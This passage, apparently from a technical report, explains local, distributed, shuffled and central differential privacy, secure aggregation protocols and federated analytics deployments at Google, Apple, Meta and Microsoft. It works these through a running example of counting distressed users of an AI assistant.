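The main advantage of local DP is that users don't have to trust anyone who handles their reports. Behnia, Birrell and colleagues (2025), in *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage*, prove a privacy bound for devices that help train a shared model. They note that the bound holds however the server behaves, provided it has no other access to the user's private data. An operator that keeps every report forever, a hacker who steals the reports and a court that demands them would all get the same noisy answers. The guarantee does not depend on sealed hardware, on servers that promise not to collude, or on encryption that is hard to break, so faster computers can't undo it.

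Users have to trust the software on their own devices to add the noise correctly, but outsiders can check that software. Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* explains that the company put its first local DP protections in the operating system so that researchers could verify its claims by reverse-engineering the code.

The guarantee does not make the server or the users honest, and it weakens as a device sends repeated reports about the same person.

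### Histograms over many categories

Many welfare questions have more than two possible answers. For example, an analyst might ask which of 100 subjects each user discussed most with the assistant that week. The simplest method extends randomized response to d categories. The device reports the true category with probability e^ε/(e^ε + d − 1) and each of the others with probability 1/(e^ε + d − 1). Li and colleagues give the variance of each estimated share, for categories that few people choose, as

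(d − 2 + e^ε) / (n(e^ε − 1)²).

With d = 2, this is the noise term for a yes/no question. With 100 categories, 10 million devices and ε = 1, the standard error is about 0.18 percentage points per category, six times that of the yes/no question. The error grows because each device reports its true category less often when there are more categories.

Google's RAPPOR system avoids this problem by having the device report a separate yes or no for every category. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic mechanism. The device writes a list of d bits, with a 1 for its own category and 0 everywhere else, then flips each bit independently with a fixed probability. Talwar and colleagues set that probability at 1/(e^ε + 1) because they compare each user's report with a blank one. The definition given above compares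 any two answers, which differ in two bits, so under it the same flipping gives a weaker guarantee, 2ε. Published values of ε can therefore differ by a factor of two for identical noise.

Another method, optimized local hashing, sends much less data. The device picks a random rule that sorts the categories into a few groups (about four at ε = 1), applies randomized response to the group that contains its own category, and sends the rule and the noisy group. For each category, the server counts the reports whose group contains it and corrects for chance matches. The variance is about 4e^ε/(n(e^ε − 1)²) regardless of the number of categories, d. In the example with 100 subjects, the standard error falls to 0.061 points. According to Li and colleagues, hashing is the better choice once d − 2 exceeds 3e^ε, which means at least eleven categories at ε = 1.

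An error of 0.061 points is still about 6,000 people, so some rare subjects will have estimated shares below zero. A common correction sets the negative shares to zero and subtracts an equal amount from each of the others until the total is 100%. This is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it can't recover rare subjects hidden by the noise.

### Distributions of a numerical measure

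An analyst needs the distribution of a measure as well as its average to see how benefits and harms are spread across a population. Suppose each device records how many minutes a week its user talks to the assistant late at night, up to a maximum of 300.

The average is easy to estimate. In stochastic rounding, each device reports either 0 or 300, and the probability of reporting 300 rises with the true figure. With 10 million devices and ε = 1, the corrected average has a standard error of about a tenth of a minute. But an average of 20 minutes could mean that everyone talks for 20 minutes, or that a few people talk for most of the night.

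An analyst can estimate the distribution by dividing the range into bins and treating them as categories. Narrower bins show more detail but add more noise, and the best width depends on the distribution, which the analyst doesn't yet know. Errors also accumulate when the analyst adds bins together. With 64 bins and hashing at ε = 1, the estimated share of users in the lower half of the range is the sum of 32 noisy numbers, and its standard error is about 0.34 points.

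Hierarchical methods reduce this accumulation by using both wide and narrow intervals. For example, the range might be split into 4 intervals, then each of those into 4, and each of those into 4 again, which gives 64 narrow bins. Each device picks one of the three levels at random and reports, with noise, which interval on that level contains its value. The analyst can then estimate the share of users in the lower half from two wide intervals, with a standard error of about 0.1 points. To find a quantile, such as the number of minutes that 95% of users stay below, the analyst adds up the estimated shares from the lowest interval upward until the total reaches 95%.

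Assigning each device to one of the three levels gives lower variance here than having every device report on all three with a third of the privacy budget for each. At small ε, using a third of the devices triples the variance, while using a third of the budget multiplies it by nine.

Li and colleagues designed a different method, the square wave mechanism, which makes use of the fact that a near miss still carries information. They scale every value v to lie between 0 and 1. The device sends a random number that is e^ε times as likely to fall at any point within a distance b of v as at any point further away. Possible reports run from −b to 1 + b, so that values near the ends have as much room around them as values in the middle. Li and colleagues choose the width that maximises an upper limit on how much information a report can carry about the true value:

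b = (εe^ε − e^ε + 1) / (2e^ε(e^ε − 1 − ε)).

At ε = 1, b is about 0.256, or 77 minutes in the example. If someone spent 120 minutes, their device would send a number between 43 and 197 about 58% of the time. Otherwise it would send a number from elsewhere in the full range of −77 to 377.

These reports form a blurred version of the true distribution, which the analyst estimates using expectation maximization. The analyst starts with a guess, such as an even spread, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each true value is for each report. Averaging these probabilities over all the reports gives the next guess, and the process repeats. After too many rounds, the estimate starts to fit the noise. Li and colleagues prevent this by smoothing the estimate after each round, replacing each bin's value with half of that value plus a quarter of each neighbour's.

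They ran the competing methods 100 times each on an artificial dataset and on real data about taxi pickup times, incomes and retirement plans. The square wave with smoothing was usually the most accurate, including for most quantiles. It did worse on incomes because people tend to report round numbers, which creates spikes that smoothing flattens. An improved hierarchical method was often the most accurate on that data. Late-night use would probably have a large spike at zero and perhaps a small cluster of very heavy users, and smoothing would blur both.

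*Consistent Estimation of Numerical Distributions under Local Differential Privacy by Wavelet Expansion* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that preserves the spikes. It describes a distribution by measuring how many more people fall in one half of the range than in the other, then repeating the comparison within each half, and so on. Each device contributes to one level of comparison, and the method prioritizes the coarse levels so that it rarely places people far from their true values. In tests on similar data, it was more accurate than the square wave overall, most clearly on spiky data with a larger ε. However, Zhao and colleagues ran the square wave with plain expectation maximization, without the smoothing step that Li and colleagues recommend. This matters little for spiky data, where smoothing reduces accuracy, but it may exaggerate the new method's advantage on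 smooth data.

### Why better noise cannot remove the error

These methods make better use of noisy reports, but the information in the reports is limited. An analyst can tell a population in which a share p of users are in distress from one in which the share is p + γ only if the two produce different patterns of reports. Under ε-local DP, every device must be at least e^−ε times as likely to send a given report as any other device is. The probability of any given report therefore differs between the two populations by a fraction of at most γ(e^ε − 1).

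The statistical evidence in one report grows with the square of that fraction, and n independent reports supply at most n times as much. The analyst can separate the two populations reliably only when the total evidence, nγ²(e^ε − 1)², reaches about 1. The smallest difference the analyst can detect is therefore roughly

γ ≈ 1 / ((e^ε − 1)√n).

For 10 million devices at ε = 1, this is about 0.018 points. Randomized response has a standard error of 0.030 points, so even this rough argument leaves little room for improvement. *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013) proves that Warner's method is an optimal way to run a survey under local privacy. The argument holds whether each report is a single bit, a long list or a paragraph of text. Better analysis on the server can't help either, because the server has only the reports.

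The limit is severe for rare conditions because a truthful "yes" is informative only when hardly anyone else sends one. Local DP requires users without the condition to send "yes" fairly often, and in the running example they outnumber users in distress 666 to 1. At ε = 1, the 10 million noisy answers estimate the rate of distress about as precisely as 16,000 truthful ones would.

The same three researchers described the loss more generally in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013). When ε is below 1, local privacy reduces the effective sample size from n people to at most ε²n. For many problems of estimating d quantities at once, the effective sample size falls to ε²n/d. They later showed in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016) that some methods reach these limits up to constant factors.

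Local DP also limits which patterns an analyst can learn. In *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008), Kasiviswanathan and colleagues showed that a class of patterns is learnable under local DP if and only if it is learnable from statistical queries, which return only approximate averages over the population and never individual records. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) restates this equivalence.

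One pattern outside this class is parity, where the outcome depends on whether a hidden set of yes/no attributes contains an odd or even number of yeses. No single attribute or small combination of them shows any link to the outcome, so a learner using only averages would need an impractical number of them to find the pattern. A central learner can find it efficiently under DP. This limitation does not affect most welfare measurement, because prevalences, averages and histograms are all statistical queries. It would matter for a harm that appeared only in complicated combinations of circumstances.

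These bounds apply when each report must be safe to reveal by itself. A system can avoid them only by preventing the server from seeing individual reports, which requires users to trust something besides their own devices.

### Deployments at Google, Apple and Microsoft

RAPPOR, which Google introduced in its Chrome browser in 2014, was the first widespread use of local differential privacy. It collected security statistics, including browsers' home page settings, from users who opted in. Google no longer uses it.

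Apple followed with a system it described in 2017. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* reports that the system reached hundreds of millions of users. According to MacRumors (2017), when someone who had opted in typed an emoji, the device immediately randomised the record and stored the result before sending anything. The uses listed in Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* include typing and emoji suggestions and finding websites that drain the battery in Safari.

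The privacy unit in that system is a single contribution, which Apple calls a "donation". Apple sets ε for each donation and limits how many a user may make. If each donation had an ε of 4 and a device made one a day, the total ε under basic composition would be 120 after 30 days. Apple attaches no identifiers to the reports, which makes them harder to combine, but this protection depends on Apple's conduct and is not part of the mathematical guarantee. Researchers have since attacked the system by exploiting the many reports that one person sends.

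Microsoft has collected usage statistics from Windows under local DP since 2017. Its system uses stochastic rounding to estimate averages, such as the time people spend in an app. The noise matters least for common quantities like these and typical emoji use.

Apple found local DP too noisy when it wanted to learn which kinds of pictures people take at popular places, for use in its Photos app. It reports that with local DP alone it could discover "only the most prominent signal". With 10 million devices at ε = 1, the formula for hashing gives each estimate a standard error of about 6,000 people, so among millions of pairs of a location and a category that nobody had photographed, some would appear by chance to have about 30,000 photographers. Apple switched to a mixed design, in which each device still adds noise but secure aggregation hides the individual reports, and eventually estimated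 frequencies for 4.5 million pairs. The results have helped to choose pictures in Photos since iOS 16.

### Apple's method for Apple Intelligence

In 2025 Apple described how it learns about the use of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from people who share device analytics. One example is Genmoji, which creates an emoji from a written description. Apple polls randomly chosen devices about whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them. A device may send a true answer or a random one, which names another fragment or reports no match. AppleInsider's *On device Apple Intelligence training seems to be based on controversial technology* reported that this would begin with iOS 18.5.

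Polling about fragments doesn't work for whole emails, so Apple uses a language model to generate a large set of artificial messages on many topics, such as invitations to play tennis, without using any customer's email. Apple converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as its topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a sample of its user's recent emails and selects the closest embedding. Apple learns which messages were selected most often across all devices. It can then create variations on those messages, perhaps replacing tennis with soccer, and repeat the process. Apple uses the resulting messages to test and train features such as email summaries.

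The noise on each device resembles local DP, but Apple's description doesn't specify the model of DP or the value of ε. Apple says it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. A threshold that low is hard to achieve with strong local DP on a large population. At ε = 1, even a yes/no question to 10 million devices gives a count with a standard error of about 3,000 people, so the noise would hide a term that a few hundred people used. To detect it, Apple would have to poll only about 10,000 devices that included those few hundred users, raise ε to about 7, or rely on more than each device's own noise for privacy.

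Apple's 2025 method probably combines local noise with protected aggregation, so users should not assume that it offers the trust-free guarantee of pure local DP. Apple's earlier work, including the Photos system, makes this combination plausible. Talwar and colleagues at Apple describe local DP as provably limited in its usefulness and propose a design that hides individual reports inside totals. Apple also says that it sees only aggregated statistics and that the signals it receives carry no IP address or account identifier. Its privacy notice of September 2026 is no more specific about the method, stating that the company may use "privacy-preserving techniques" to collect aggregated trends from users who share analytics, including trends in the content that Apple Intelligence processes.

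Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* that voting on artificial texts also has practical drawbacks. In one leading method of this type, the server sends thousands of candidate texts to every participating device and must wait for the votes before starting the next round. Tens of rounds can take hours, and phones are not always available. Bao and colleagues also point out that DP does not prevent an artificial text from closely resembling one person's unusual message, which some users would find unacceptable even if the guarantee held.

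Their alternative contacts each device at most twice. The devices help identify groups of similar texts that many people have written. The system then publishes a noisy average for each group, from which a language model can write new examples. On four benchmarks, the results were about as useful as those of a leading method that gives one trusted party all the texts. But the design gains this accuracy by relying on two servers that do not collude, which gives up the main advantage of local DP.

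## Secure aggregation and noise shared among devices

Secure aggregation lets a server compute a total from reports it cannot read. The noise then has to hide only one person's effect on the total, as in central DP, but no trusted party has to hold the reports.

### Masks that cancel out

Suppose three devices, A, B and C, hold the answers 1, 0 and 1. Each pair agrees on a random number between 0 and 99 that the server doesn't know. A and B agree on 37, A and C on 85, and B and C on 62. In each pair, one device adds the number to its answer and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic is modulo 100, so totals wrap around at 100 as hours do at 12 on a clock.

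| Device | Answer | Masks | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | + 37 + 85 | 23 |
| B | 0 | − 37 + 62 | 25 |
| C | 1 | − 85 − 62 | 54 |

The reports add up to 102, which is 2 modulo 100, the correct number of "yes" answers. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The server learns nothing from a single report, since a random mask makes every value from 0 to 99 equally likely whatever the answer was.

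The modulus only has to exceed the largest possible total, so 24-bit numbers are enough for 10 million yes/no answers. Devices can agree on masks without direct contact by using a key exchange. Each device publishes one key through the server and keeps another private. Any two devices can then compute the same secret number, each from its own private key and the other's public key. A pseudorandom generator expands that number into as many masks as the question needs, so a device can mask a histogram with thousands of entries the same way it masks a single answer.

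### Devices that drop out

Phones can lose their connections before reporting. If C does, the reports from A and B add up to 48, which is their true total of 1 plus 47 in leftover masks. In 2017, Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published a solution that uses secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of pieces reveals it and fewer reveal nothing.

The standard method, due to Adi Shamir, picks a random line whose height at zero is the secret. If the secret is 12 and the slope is 7, the line's heights at 1, 2 and 3 are 19, 26 and 33, and each of three devices receives one of them. Any two heights determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single height is compatible with every possible secret. The designer can require more than two heights by replacing the line with a curve of higher degree.

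Before reporting, each device splits its private key into pieces and shares them among the other devices. If a device drops out, enough of the remaining devices send the server their pieces of its key, and the server recalculates the missing device's masks and removes them.

If C's report were only late, that step would be dangerous, because the server could use the report, 54, and C's masks to work out that C's answer was 1. So each device also adds a second mask that it shares with no other device, and splits the secret behind this mask among the others too. The others reveal pieces of that secret if the device reported, or pieces of its key if it dropped out, and an honest device never reveals both for the same device.

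In the 2017 protocol, every device exchanges masks with every other, so 10 million devices would form about 50 trillion pairs. James Bell and colleagues showed in 2020 that each device needs to exchange masks with only a small random set of neighbours, whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of devices. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) reports that Google has since put a protocol with this slower growth into use.

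Even with fewer neighbours, the devices must complete several rounds together. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ten suitable devices check in each second, so gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and the first may have dropped out by the time the last arrive. The server continues without devices that miss a deadline, so people with old phones or poor connections are more likely to be missing from the total.

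### Two servers that do not collude

Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh described in 2017, avoids the rounds by using two servers run by different organisations. Each device splits its answer into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each server. With arithmetic again modulo 100, A could split its 1 into 64 and 37, B its 0 into 18 and 82, and C its 1 into 91 and 10. The first server adds up its pieces and gets 73, and the second gets 29. These add up to 102, which is 2 modulo 100.

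The devices don't need information about each other, and if one drops out, its answer is left out of the total. Each device also attaches a proof that its hidden answer is within the permitted range. In exchange, users have to trust that the two organisations won't collude, because together they could read every answer.

Finding the second organisation is a practical obstacle, because it has to be independent of the operator and, in Prio, do about as much work. *Heli* (Lehmkuhl, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that puts almost all the work on one server. To add up 32 yes/no answers from each of 10 million devices, the main server uses about 23 hours of one processor core's time, and the other uses 8 milliseconds after a one-time setup. Lehmkuhl and colleagues suggest that a non-profit with a small budget could run the second server. In a study of distress, a mental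 health charity could therefore run it while the assistant's maker runs the main one.

Engineers are still turning Prio's successors into internet standards. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the cryptography. Its main scheme, Prio3, can compute any statistic that comes from summing suitably encoded answers, including averages, standard deviations and histograms. Draft 22 is dated August 2026, and the final document will be informational, not a formal standard.

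*Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) describes the messages that devices and servers exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, had planned for the document to leave its working group in December 2023. As of draft 20, dated 21 October 2026, the group had reached consensus, but the IETF still listed the document as needing a revision and held up by another document it refers to.

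### One message from each device

In May 2026 Gascón and Raykova announced a protocol that doesn't need several rounds or a second company. Google will use it for Android SafetyCore, a system service that supports on-device safety features, such as protection from unwanted content. Google aims to measure how often SafetyCore's classifiers are right across many phones without seeing the content that triggered them. A welfare study would need a similar measurement for a distress detector.

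The protocol matches the design in *Willow*. Each device encrypts its answer with a fresh random key. It then encrypts that key so that only a committee of other devices can open it, and sends both ciphertexts in one message. The server adds up the encrypted answers and, separately, the encrypted keys. The committee then decrypts only the total of the keys for the server, and this combined key opens only the total of the answers.

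For this to work, the encryption has to survive addition. A version with small numbers shows how it does. Let the device choose a secret key k and a small random error e, and encrypt its answer x as

c = 123k + 10e + x (modulo 1009).

| Device | Answer x | Key k | Error e | Ciphertext c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 257 |
| B | 0 | −1 | −2 | 866 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 400 |

The ciphertexts add up to 1,523, or 514 modulo 1009. The committee reveals that the keys add up to 4. The server subtracts 123 × 4 = 492 and gets 22. The errors contribute only multiples of 10, so the last digit, 2, is the total.

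Without the errors, anyone who knew or guessed an answer could find the key by division. With numbers this small, anyone could also find the key by trying every possibility. In the real scheme, 123 and k become polynomials with thousands of coefficients, and recovering an answer requires solving the ring learning with errors problem, which concerns lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe that this problem is hard even for quantum computers. Bell-Clark and colleagues prove that knowing the combined key doesn't help the server decrypt any single report, provided that the problem is hard and the errors are slightly larger than usual.

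The committee in their experiments has 100 members. Each member generates its own part of the decryption key and secret-shares it with the rest, so decryption still works if some members drop out. Most members must be honest and not collude with the server, but any number of ordinary devices can be dishonest. According to Gascón and Raykova, a device serves on a committee only occasionally, when it is available. Other devices or an outside party carry out a further check that stops a dishonest server from using the committee to decrypt one user's key, though the server can still leave out any devices it chooses.

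Figures from Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest that a weekly survey would be practical. With 10 million devices and up to 1,000 numbers in each answer, each device would upload about 80 kilobytes. It would need up to 1.8 seconds to prove that it had formed its encrypted key properly, which it could do before it had an answer to send. The server would need up to 0.407 seconds of processor time per device, mostly to check the proofs. An earlier protocol, Flamingo, needs only 0.0025 seconds, but its devices have to wait for each other. For the running example, the server would need about 1,100 processor-hours, which would cost less than $5 at the cloud price Bell-Clark and colleagues used.

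Guarding against a dishonest server takes more work, because the parties that check the server have to examine every contribution. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) replaces these checks with one short proof that covers 8 million devices and takes less than a second to check. The paper also closes a gap in Willow's security proof. An attacker who controls a device and sees the server's traffic could try to submit a key that cancels out other devices' keys, leaving a victim's key exposed. Hafezi and colleagues showed that ruling this out requires a stronger kind of proof from each device than Willow's security proof had assumed.

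*OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024), an alternative to Willow, also needs only one message per device for each total, and avoids complicated procedures for choosing a committee. According to the International Association for Cryptologic Research's notice of a newer protocol, TACITA, neither Willow nor OPA has "input soundness", a property that would prevent the server from manipulating the devices' ciphertexts (IACR, 2025).

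### Why an exact total is not yet private

None of these protocols limits what the total itself reveals. In the example with three devices, B's owner knows that B's answer was 0, so when the operator publishes a total of 2, the owner can conclude that A and C both answered "yes". Barnes and colleagues mention the extreme case of a batch with only one report, where the sum is that person's answer.

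A larger total has the same weakness if enough users collude. Chen, Cormode and colleagues (2023) note in *Federated Experiment Design under Distributed Differential Privacy* that secure aggregation alone gives no formal differential privacy guarantee. To provide one, someone has to add noise before the total becomes visible.

With two servers, each can add the full amount of noise to its own total, so one honest server is enough to protect privacy. At ε = 1, the combined noise on the distress count would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 people, compared with 1.4 under central DP.

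### Distributed DP

With a single server, the devices can supply the noise through distributed DP, in which only the sum has to satisfy the DP inequality. If M is the procedure on each device, the requirement is that

Pr[Σ M(xᵢ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Σ M(x′ᵢ) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible totals and any two sets of answers, x and x′, that differ in one person's answer.

The noise must be a whole number, because secure aggregation adds whole numbers modulo some limit. Laplace noise has a whole-number version, in which each value is e^−ε times as likely as the value one step closer to zero. A sum of n independent small random numbers can have exactly this distribution. Each of the n devices draws two numbers from a Pólya distribution, which for large n almost always gives zero, and adds their difference to its answer.

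In the running example at ε = 1, the combined noise again has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. On average, only about one of the 10 million devices adds anything other than zero. The total is protected because no one knows whether any device added noise, or how much. The noise gives individual reports practically no protection, so their privacy depends on the server being unable to read them.

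When a device drops out, its share of the noise is missing from the total. A device that colludes with the server has the same effect, because the server can subtract that device's noise. In this example, ε would rise from 1 to about 1.1 if a tenth of the noise were missing, and to about 1.7 if half were missing. Designers therefore have each device add more than its share. If they assume that at least half of the devices will report honestly, doubling each device's share keeps ε at 1 or below. When every device reports, the noise is then about 1.9 people, which barely affects a national count.

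The margin fails if the assumption is wrong. Hartmann and Kairouz warn that a malicious server could violate the assumption by adding enough fake devices that contribute no noise, or could tamper with the exchange of keys. In the SafetyCore protocol, the committee helps to unlock only a total that already contains DP noise, but Gascón and Raykova don't state the protocol's ε.

Researchers studying welfare would want many related counts, such as distress by age, region and language. *Distributed HDMM* (Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from central DP to this task. The server works out a smaller or better-chosen set of measurements from which it can reconstruct all the counts, with less total error than adding separate noise to each overlapping count would produce. It sends this plan to the devices, which calculate their own contributions, add whole-number noise with a bell-shaped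 distribution, and report through secure aggregation. In simulations with thousands of devices and workloads based on census data, the protocol took less than a minute. It was about as accurate as the central version and much more accurate than local DP.

Google's first deployment of distributed DP had a far weaker guarantee. Hartmann and Kairouz describe how Android phones trained Smart Text Selection, a model that predicts what text a user wants to select. The ε was in the hundreds, and a bound of e^100 or more is too loose to exclude anything. They argue that the noise helped anyway, because in their tests it more than halved the model's tendency to memorise unusual training examples. Those tests covered only the attack they tried, so they don't guarantee protection against others. The ε was large because training a model takes many rounds of updates to many numbers. A small ε is realistic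 for a weekly count of distressed users, which needs only one number.

### The shuffle model

Another way to reduce the noise is to hide who sent each report. In the shuffle model, each device randomises its report and sends it to a shuffler, which removes identifying details, mixes the reports and passes them to the server. The shuffler could be an independent company or a chain of servers that each mix the encrypted reports. Google described such a system, Prochlo, in 2017.

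Mixing strengthens the guarantee because an observer no longer knows which report belongs to the target. In *Hiding Among the Clones* (2021), Vitaly Feldman, Audra McMillan and Kunal Talwar proved how much it helps. If each of n devices uses a procedure that satisfies ε₀-local DP, the shuffled reports satisfy (ε, δ)-DP with

ε ≤ ln(1 + [(e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1)] · [8√(e^ε₀ ln(4/δ)/n) + 8e^ε₀/n]),

provided that ε₀ is at most ln(n/(16 ln(2/δ))). The square root contains most of the effect. For a fixed ε₀, the shuffled ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, because a larger crowd offers more reports that could have come from the target.

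With 10 million devices and δ = 10⁻⁹, shuffling reports randomised at ε₀ = 1 gives a guarantee of about ε = 0.009. An analyst who accepts ε = 1 after shuffling can work backwards from the theorem and let each device randomise at ε₀ = 9.9. Under randomized response, a device would then send a false answer about once in 20,500 times. About 490 of the 10 million answers would be false, and the noise in the count would have a standard deviation of about 22 people. The theorem covers every local procedure and its bound is looser than necessary for yes/no questions, so a more specific calculation would allow even less noise.

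But at ε₀ = 9.9 a report has little protection if someone can trace it to its sender. If the shuffler and the server colluded, or an internet address stayed attached after shuffling, someone who knew nothing else about the sender could be about 97% sure that a "yes" was true. The content of a report can also identify its sender, even with no address attached. This isn't a problem for a yes/no answer, but it might be for a sentence about someone's marriage.

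For yes/no questions, shuffled answers and a secure total give the server the same information, the number of "yes" reports. Shuffling is more useful when answers are hard to express as sums, because the server receives whole reports and can analyse them in several ways.

### The models on the running example

The table compares the models for the count of 15,000 users in distress at ε = 1. The sampling error is 122 people for every model. The figure for shuffling uses δ = 10⁻⁹, and the others use δ = 0.

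| Model | Noise added for privacy (standard deviation) | Total standard error | Who could read individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central DP | 1.4 people | 122 people | The trusted party |
| Two servers, each adding full noise | 1.9 people | 122 people | Both servers together |
| Distributed DP, allowing for half the noise to be missing | 1.9 people | 122 people | The server with enough of the helping devices |
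| Shuffle model | 22 people | 124 people | The server with the shuffler |
| Local DP | 3,000 people | 3,000 people | No one, beyond the limit set by ε |

For this count, distributed DP is almost as accurate as central DP and doesn't require users to trust any single party. Accuracy falls sharply only if users won't trust any combination of outside parties, which leaves local DP. If the analyst treats two weeks as independent samples, a change of about 340 people (2%) between them would be distinguishable from chance under central or distributed DP. Under local DP, the change would have to be about 8,400 people (56%).

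These figures again assume a perfect detector. With a real detector, slightly misjudging its specificity could cause more error than the privacy noise under every privacy model, including local DP.

Secure totals are also less flexible than individual reports. With local DP, an analyst who collects a noisy answer and a language setting from each device can decide later to compare languages. With secure aggregation, the devices have to count each language separately from the start, because the server can't sort individual answers by language afterwards.

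### Assumptions about computing power

Unlike local DP, most of these designs rely on mathematical problems with no known fast solution. An operator could store encrypted reports and read them years later if someone found a fast solution. Under distributed DP, the reports would then show almost everyone's true answer, because nearly every device adds zero noise.

Pairwise masking usually relies on key exchange over elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Willow's lattice encryption is meant to resist such a computer, and Bell-Clark and colleagues chose its settings so that the best known attacks would take at least 2¹²⁸ steps. Willow's proofs of honest behaviour rely on elliptic curves, but a forged proof would help an attacker only while a collection was running and wouldn't decrypt old reports. *Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation via Code-Based Homomorphic Encryption*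 (2026) builds encryption with the same additive properties from error-correcting codes, in case lattice problems turn out to be easier than expected.

When a device splits an answer between two servers, neither piece alone reveals anything about the answer, no matter how much computing power is used. But in the protocol that Geoghegan and colleagues are standardising, the device encrypts both pieces and uploads them to the leading server, which forwards the second piece to its partner. If the encryption failed, the leading server could read both pieces and recover the answer. Deleting the encrypted reports after each collection would remove this danger, but users cannot check that an operator deletes them.

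## Federated analytics in practice: from query to published figure

Besides a protocol for adding up private reports, a working system needs a way to send a question to millions of phones, collect answers from phones that are often offline, and turn the answers into a figure. This process is called federated analytics, which Ramage and Mazzocchi (2020) defined in *Federated Analytics* as applying data science methods to raw data that stays on users' devices.

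In federated analytics, analysts have to choose their questions in advance because the company keeps no individual records. In ordinary telemetry, devices upload individual records and the company stores them, so analysts can come back later with new questions.

Federated analytics grew out of federated learning, in which devices train a shared model. Google's engineers wanted to know how well a model predicted people's next words, so they had phones measure its accuracy on their owners' typing and upload only the score. The two methods now need different systems. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) reports that federated learning sends a large model to hundreds or thousands of devices at a time over many rounds, while analytics sends a small query to as many as billions of devices, usually once.

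### The life of a query

To get a weekly count of users in distress in each country, an analyst writes a query in two parts. One part, usually in the database language SQL, runs on each device and produces the user's country and a 1 or 0 for whether the user is in distress. The other sets how the server combines the answers, how much noise it adds and the smallest group it may report. *Mayfly* (Bian, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system of the same name, in which a second engineer has to approve the query. *LAFA* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents language-model agents that draft such queries from a question in plain English.

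Devices fetch the query when they are ready. In Meta's system, part of a platform called PAPAYA, phones contact the server at random times, at most twice a day, and download all active queries together. A phone can refuse a query whose privacy settings are weaker than its own limits. It can also skip a query at random, which strengthens privacy because no one knows whose data went into the total.

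Each phone then runs its part of the query on its own records. In Mayfly, a phone waits until the week is over so that one contribution bound can cover the whole week. It also tracks which weeks it has already reported so that none counts twice. It reports only on weeks that begin after the analyst submits the query. This prevents anyone from searching users' past records, but it also means that researchers studying welfare must submit their query before the harm they want to measure occurs.

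If a phone's numbers add up to more than the contribution bound C, the phone scales them all down so that they add up to C. A yes/no answer needs no scaling. In Meta's system, the phone checks that it is connected to sealed hardware running a known program before it sends its answer. The program adds each answer to a running total and discards the original. Google's Mayfly adds up thousands of reports in the memory of ordinary servers before saving anything to disk. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rigorously prevent someone from logging or inspecting individual reports, so users have to trust Google's internal controls.

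Once enough devices have reported, the server adds noise to each country's figures and drops countries with too few reports. Dropping small categories matters most when the devices supply the category names. If users typed in a health condition, for example, just listing it in the results could reveal that someone has it.

Finally, the server releases the figures. Meta's system can publish partial results every few hours, dividing the privacy budget among the releases. Mayfly waits for slow devices, publishes one result per week and discards anything that arrives later.

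### Meta's test on nearly 100 million phones

Srinivas and colleagues tested Meta's system by measuring how quickly nearly 100 million Android phones received responses over the network. The system had collected about 85% of the data after 16 hours, 90% after a day and 96% after four days.

They then compared the resulting histograms with the true ones, measuring error as the largest difference in the share of the data that falls in any set of bins. Without noise, the error was well below 1 percentage point, and central DP at ε = 1 barely changed it. Local DP at the same ε raised it to about 2 points, which may be tolerable for network speeds but not for rare harms.

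Meta's engineers first found percentiles by repeated guessing, which took 8 to 12 rounds of questions. They now get any percentile from a single round, using a hierarchy of wide and narrow intervals. After 48 hours, every percentile estimate was within about a third of a percentage point of its true position.

Two features of the test would not carry over to a study of welfare. Srinivas and colleagues could calculate coverage and error only because Meta had stored the same measurements centrally for the evaluation. A study of distress would have no such copy. Meta also sets ε for each query and relies on analysts not to query the same data repeatedly. The system can run about 100 queries at once, and if a phone answered all of them at ε = 1, its total ε under basic composition would be 100.

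### Mayfly and quantities of different sizes

Bian and colleagues name assistant accuracy and user satisfaction among the possible uses of Mayfly, which makes it the closest existing system to the one a welfare study would need. The use they report on, however, is estimating carbon emissions from travel, using location histories from people who opted in. Mayfly has computed over 4 million statistics across more than 500 million devices, with an ε of 2 per device per week. If a device reported every week, its total ε after a year would be 104 under basic composition.

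A walk covers a few kilometres and a flight covers thousands, so a contribution bound loose enough for flights requires too much noise to measure walks accurately. With one bound for everything, the average error in the number of trips was 19.5% at ε = 2. Dividing the privacy budget among 27 combinations of measure and means of transport reduced it to 9.1%. Bian and colleagues instead had each phone divide every number by the 95th percentile for its kind before applying a single bound, and the server reversed the scaling after adding noise. This reduced the error to 2.8%, close to their target of 3% overall.

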